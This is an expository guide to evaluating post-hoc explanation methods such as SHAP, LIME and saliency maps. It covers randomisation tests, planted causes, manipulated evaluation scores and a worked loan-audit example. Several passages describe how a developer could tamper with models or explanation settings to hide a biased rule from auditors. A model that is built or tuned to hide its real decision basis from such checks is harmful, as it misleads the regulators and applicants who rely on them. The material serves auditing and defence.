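The dispute over activation patching was largely about claims that went further than the measurements behind them. An evaluator can guard against this by settling the claim first and only then choosing the tests. A workable order is:

1. Write down the claim that the explanation has to support, and what would show it to be wrong.
2. Decide who could tamper with the inputs, the model or the explanation settings.
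3. Run the cheap tests: edit the model without changing its outputs, randomise it, and change the baseline.
4. Plant a known cause in a model of the same kind and check whether the method finds it.
5. If someone could tamper, search for an attack.
6. Change whatever the explanation names and see whether the real model's output changes as claimed.

### What is the claim, and who could tamper?

An evaluator can test the claim that "covering the hospital tag changes the predicted age by less than a month on 95% of X-rays" by covering the tag and measuring the change, whereas "the classifier looks at the bones" is too vague to test. A precise claim also matters because an explanation can support one claim and not another. For example, SHAP scores can correctly divide up the gap between an applicant's result and the average without showing whether another year in the same job would help the applicant.

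*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating three things: the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation under consideration, and how to measure an answer's error. A researcher can still choose all three to favour a particular explanation. But if readers know, for example, that the researcher considered only four candidate circuits, they can treat that restriction as an assumption instead of a finding.

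The choice of tests also depends on who might tamper. Noppel and Wressnegger classify attackers by whether they control the inputs, the model or the whole system, including the explanation method. The table applies their categories to this choice and adds the case in which nobody tampers.

| Who could tamper | What they could change | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing, though training or careless settings can still mislead | Cheap tests and a planted cause |
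| Someone who submits inputs | One photograph or application | A search over small changes to inputs |
| The developer | The model's weights or wiring | Direct queries, using data that the developer did not select |
| A developer who also picks the explanation settings | The model, the method, the baseline and the reference data | Explanations that the evaluator computes, or none |

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that people who ask for an explanation of a decision about themselves are usually in the last situation. A company that develops a skin cancer detector with doctors wants its explanations to be helpful, but a bank that has refused a loan would rather give an explanation the customer can't contest. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and often the reference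 data, so it can keep a combination that gives a convenient answer without forging anything.

Their 2022 examples show how much an explanation can change with these choices. Four methods gave clearly different attributions for the same person and income model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are averaged) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain a shared prediction quite differently for the two models. In a toy example with two groups of people, SHAP moved almost all the credit from one feature to another when the reference data changed from one group to everyone.

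Bordt and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often a bank could get the answer it wants. Both explanations of the diabetes prediction may be correct, since they describe different models. But that doesn't help a customer much, because the bank chooses which of two equally accurate models to use.

The law often requires explanations in these adversarial situations. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, and a non-binding passage mentions a right to an explanation. Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the GDPR creates no general right to an explanation. The EU's AI Act, still a draft at the time, required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but did not specify what that meant technically. An evaluator working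 to a legal standard therefore has to check what the final text requires and whether a post-hoc explanation is the best way to meet it.

### Cheap tests, and why passing them proves little

The cheap tests come early because they can rule out a method before anyone spends money on a larger study. The evaluator checks whether the explanation changes when they add the same amount to every logit, and whether it stays the same when they scramble the weights or the training labels. Either result counts against the method. They also recompute the explanation with several reasonable baselines. If a claim holds for only one baseline out of five, the method isn't necessarily at fault, but the claim has to name that baseline.

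Even a popular method can do badly in this comparison. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier on a breast cancer dataset to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two classifiers were hard to tell apart. This is a reason to run the comparison, but it doesn't settle whether SHAP is reliable, because the results cover individual patients and don't measure how often this happens across the dataset.

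Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A sound method has to pass them, but an unsound one may pass too. Some invented numbers show how little a pass can then mean. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a method is sound for the job. A sound method passes the test 95% of the time, and an unsound one passes 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the method is sound becomes

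$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60} \approx 0.61 \ \text{ after a pass,} \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.40} \approx 0.11 \ \text{ after a failure.}$$

A pass raises the evaluator's belief from 50% to only about 61%, while a failure cuts it to about 11%, because unsound methods pass so often. If only 10% of them passed, a pass would raise the belief to about 90%. One test aimed at the fault the evaluator fears is therefore more useful than several easy ones. Easy tests also tend to overlap. Randomising the same weights twice and comparing the maps with two similarity measures adds hardly any information beyond doing it once with one measure.

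In the extreme case, a method passes a test by definition. SHAP values are defined to add up to the right total, so checking the sum may reveal a bug in the software but not whether the method suits the task.

### Comparing a finding with random networks

When a finding comes down to a number, such as a probe's accuracy, the evaluator can turn the randomisation test into a proper significance test. *The Dead Salmons* sets out the procedure. The evaluator makes $B$ randomised versions of the network, runs the entire analysis on each, and computes

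$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random results at least as good}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the trained network and at least 80% on 3 of 99 random networks. Then $p = (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, a result this good would occur at most 4% of the time.

Because of the added 1, $p$ can never be smaller than $1/(B+1)$. Twenty random networks are enough to get $p$ below 0.05, provided none of them matches the trained one. An evaluator who tests many layers and reports the best needs more. With 12 layers, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.0042, so the evaluator needs at least 239 random networks before any layer can reach it.

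*The Dead Salmons* points out that none of this requires training a new language model. The evaluator can reinitialise one block of layers, or rotate the activations at random, with no more computation than a single pass through the network. The kind of randomisation determines what the test shows. Using a fully random network tests whether training contributed anything, while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers added to them.

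A small $p$ also doesn't mean a large effect, as the experiment on place names showed, so the evaluator should report both the $p$-value and the effect size. Neither shows that the network uses the information when it produces an answer.

### Planting a cause and searching for attacks

A planted cause tests the method on a task close to its real use. For text classification, Sarpong and Commey list the main limitation of such tests as the need for the constructed task to match the fault the user is looking for. If a hospital worries about a slight tint from one scanner, the evaluator should plant slight tints rather than large watermarks.

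It helps to plant the cause at several strengths and to include a control model without it. The control is essential because, in the X-ray experiments, the maps highlighted the hospital's tag whether or not the network relied on it. Testing several strengths shows the method's detection limit, the weakest cause it reliably finds. If the method misses every tint below a certain strength, an explanation of the real model that shows no tint can only rule out tints above that strength.

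If someone could tamper, the evaluator should then play the attacker, with the powers assigned to the attacker in step 2:

- Against someone who submits inputs, the evaluator searches for small changes to a photograph that move the heatmap but not the prediction.
- Against a developer, they fine-tune a copy of the model to hide a feature, and measure how much accuracy this costs. A cheap success shows that a developer could have hidden the feature, not that this one did.
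- Against a developer who picks the settings, they list the settings that an expert would accept and compute the explanation for each. This takes no optimiser, and it reveals the range of answers from which the developer could choose.

The evaluator can check that the search is strong enough by first running it on a method with a known weakness, such as the plain gradient of a ReLU network. If the search fails to break that method, its failure to break another one is little evidence that the other can be trusted.

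### Does the model respond as the explanation predicts?

In the last step, the evaluator tests the explanation's claim on the model. If the explanation attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts, the evaluator lowers the debts and checks whether the model approves the loan. If a heatmap highlights a tag in an image, the evaluator covers it and checks whether the prediction changes. If an explanation attributes a language model's answer to a hint in the prompt, the evaluator removes the hint and checks whether the answer changes back. The evaluator should write down the expected change beforehand, since almost any result can seem to fit an explanation afterwards.

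This step would probably have exposed the edited classifier whose heatmap moved from a soccer ball to the corner of the photograph. Covering the ball should change the probability of "soccer ball" a lot, while covering the corner should hardly change it.

Interventions can mislead as well. Covering the tag with a grey box produces an image unlike the training data, so a change in the output may be due to the box and be wrongly attributed to the tag. Trying several ways to hide the tag, such as blurring it or copying the surrounding background over it, makes this mistake less likely.

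An evaluator should switch parts of a network on as well as off, because switching them off one at a time isn't enough when two parts do the same job. In a minimal example from *The Dead Salmons*, two units $A$ and $B$ both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. "Only $A$ matters" and "only $B$ matters" both fit, and neither is simpler. But if the evaluator sets $B$ to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which refutes the claim that only $A$ matters. Setting $A$ to 1 refutes the other claim in the same way.

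### Steering the evaluation scores

The best score in a published comparison isn't enough reason to choose a method, because scores can depend on how the test was set up. Many comparisons use a deletion test, a version of the occlusion test that replaces the highest-ranked pixels a few at a time. A low score is good because it means the classifier's output falls quickly. Whoever runs the test must choose what replaces the pixels, how many to replace at each step and whether to rescale the attributions first.

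*From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) showed that these decisions can change which method scores better. On MNIST digits, with random noise as the replacement, the gradient scored 20.23 and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) scored 25.19, where lower is better. With blurring, LRP came out ahead, at 19.31 to the gradient's 22.96. Both replacements are common, so a researcher who prefers LRP can switch to blurring without raising suspicion.

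They then looked for settings that favoured one method over the others. They could choose from three replacements and three step sizes, with or without rescaling, which gave 18 combinations. The table gives their 2024 scores for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (usual settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
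| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The choice of settings can put each method first, although sometimes only by a tiny margin. But on ImageNet photographs and pictures of clothes, the gradient stayed ahead under every choice of settings reported in 2024.

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under all 18 combinations and averaging the ranks. In their 2024 results, the gradient ranked last on this average, although it had ranked first on three of the four datasets with the usual settings. The average ranks varied a lot between settings, so the order is uncertain. An average is harder to manipulate than a single score, but it still depends on the choice of settings and on which other methods are in the comparison.

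The problem arises even in a linear model. Consider one with two features, the first with a weight of 3 and a value of 1, the second with a weight of 1 and a value of 5. Replacing a feature with zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second. Adding noise of 0.5 to a feature changes the output by its weight times the noise, which is 1.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the order reverses. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) accordingly reports that for linear models, replacing pixels with zero favours integrated gradients and gradient times input, while adding uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

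They found the same instability in 2024 when they ranked more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. Insertion, the reverse test, starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Its rankings were much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike real photographs. The test therefore mostly rewards methods that quickly get the classifier past such images.

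Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without producing strange images. None of the existing replacements they tested in 2024 did both well. They propose synthesising an image that brings the activations of the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This improved the trade-off, but it relies on feature visualization, so it would be a poor choice if the model's developer might have tampered with the network.

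### Scores without a known answer, and checklists

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a score called AXE that avoids artificial inputs. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for one person, finds the real people most similar to that person on those features alone, and uses the model's decisions for them to guess its decision for that person. The score is the share of correct guesses. If the model decides by gender, people of the same gender get the same decision, so an explanation that ranks gender highest scores well.

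One test of AXE used ten models like those that Slack and colleagues designed in 2020 to hide a biased rule from LIME and SHAP. For each model, the test compared an explanation that named the sensitive feature with one that named a decoy, and AXE ranked the true explanation first every time. Two common scores, which add noise to features and measure how the output changes, ranked it first in only half of their tests. On the German loan data, one of these scores gave the true explanation 0.03 and the false one 0.15, because noisy rows trigger the model's harmless rule just as LIME's rows do. AXE gave them 1.00 and 0.68.

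This result is useful, but the task suited AXE because each model's decisions depended on a single feature. AXE also measures whether a feature predicts the decision, not whether the model uses it. In the town where each ethnic group lives in its own district, an explanation naming ethnicity and one naming district would both score 1, whichever feature the model uses.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. It is based on the choices behind each method, such as what it means for a feature to be missing, which reference the method compares against and which artificial inputs count as nearby. By this standard, "We computed SHAP values" is incomplete unless the researcher also explains how they filled in the missing features. Sarpong and Commey also advise using several evaluation measures and reporting where the measures disagree.

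*The Dead Salmons* also argues that researchers should say whether several explanations fit equally well and, if so, report all of them instead of an arbitrary one. They should give the uncertainty, the comparison with random networks and the scope of the claim. These requirements apply to probes and circuits as well as attributions.

AXE can expose a bad explanation without anyone's cooperation, as long as the evaluator has the model's decisions for enough real people. A checklist catches careless omissions and lets readers object to an odd choice, but it depends on honest answers. Even a lender who answers truthfully could have picked the most flattering settings.

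### Explore, test or simplify?

The most cautious users of post-hoc explanations treat them only as a source of hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues recommended this for feature visualization in 2024, and *The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because such work generates hypotheses instead of testing them. A wrong hypothesis then wastes only the time it takes to test. But people can test only what the method suggests. A developer whose saliency maps never reveal a blurred background may never think to check for one.

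Testing a method on a specific task supports stronger conclusions, but only about similar cases. If SHAP finds planted gender penalties above a certain size in one type of model, an evaluator can use it to look for such penalties in similar models. The result doesn't carry over to image classifiers, or to models whose developers prepared for the test.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and instead use interpretable models, such as a short list of rules. The model is then its own explanation, so the two can't differ. Bordt and colleagues agreed in 2022 that interpretable models are the only solution for anyone who refuses to give the developer any discretion, though they thought this might hold back innovation. They expected simple models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this with a hostile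 developer. A developer can still choose among many simple models, and readers can't tell from a coefficient for "district" that district stands in for ethnicity.

For a loan model with twenty columns, Rudin's position seems the right place to start. The lender can train a simple model and measure how much less accurate it is than a black box. If the difference is small, there is little reason to deploy the black box and then argue about its explanations. A short list of rules over pixels would hardly work for photographs, so task-specific tests are the realistic choice there when much depends on the answer, and exploration is enough for ordinary debugging.

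### An auditor and a loan model

Suppose a lender already uses a black-box model and offers an auditor the SHAP values for 1,000 decisions. The values for gender are close to zero for every applicant, and the lender concludes that the model doesn't use gender. The numbers in this example are invented.

The auditor first restates the lender's conclusion as a testable claim that changing only the recorded gender would change the decision for fewer than 1% of applicants. The lender trained the model, computed the SHAP values and chose the reference rows, so the auditor assumes the strongest kind of tampering. The auditor asks for permission to query the model and for a random sample of applications with the decisions those applicants received. If the model's outputs don't match the decisions, the lender has supplied a different model from the one it uses.

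Next the auditor asks which reference rows the lender used to compute the SHAP values. Suppose the model adds up its features on the log-odds scale and subtracts 0.4 for women. Compared with a reference set that is half women, a woman's gender gets a SHAP value of $-0.4 \times (1 - 0.5) = -0.2$. If the lender compared women only with women and men only with men, gender would get a value of zero for everyone. These values would be correctly computed but would hide the penalty the audit is looking for, so the auditor recomputes them with a mixed reference set.

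If gender still scores near zero, the auditor trains models of the same type on the lender's data with planted penalties of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 for women. If SHAP clearly reveals the two larger penalties but sampling noise hides the smaller ones, the near-zero score rules out only the larger penalties, and only if the lender's model treats artificial rows like real ones. To check for a hidden switch that changes the model's behaviour on artificial rows, the auditor compares its predictions for those rows with its predictions for the nearest real applicants. They also try LIME, because a detector trained on SHAP's rows may miss LIME's.

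Finally, the auditor takes 1,000 randomly chosen applications, changes only the recorded gender and runs the model again. A row with one altered entry usually still describes a plausible applicant, so it would be hard for a hidden switch to detect. If 40 decisions change, the claim is false, whatever the SHAP values were. If none change, the true share of decisions that would change is probably below 0.3%, because at 0.3% the chance of seeing no change in 1,000 applications would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%.

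The decisive test didn't require the lender's SHAP values. Bordt and colleagues likewise advised in 2022 that examiners who can query a model should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. SHAP values that the auditor computes can still help when there are dozens of columns and too many combinations to test, because they can suggest which to test first.

Changing the recorded gender doesn't show whether the model uses substitutes for gender, either. A model that penalises part-time work would pass this test, even if most part-time applicants are women. To find such effects, the auditor can compare approval rates for men and women, both overall and among people who would have repaid. The second comparison is harder because the lender has repayment records only for people whose loans it approved. The auditor can report how much the recorded gender changes decisions and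 how much approval rates differ, but should not cite the lender's SHAP values as evidence for either.
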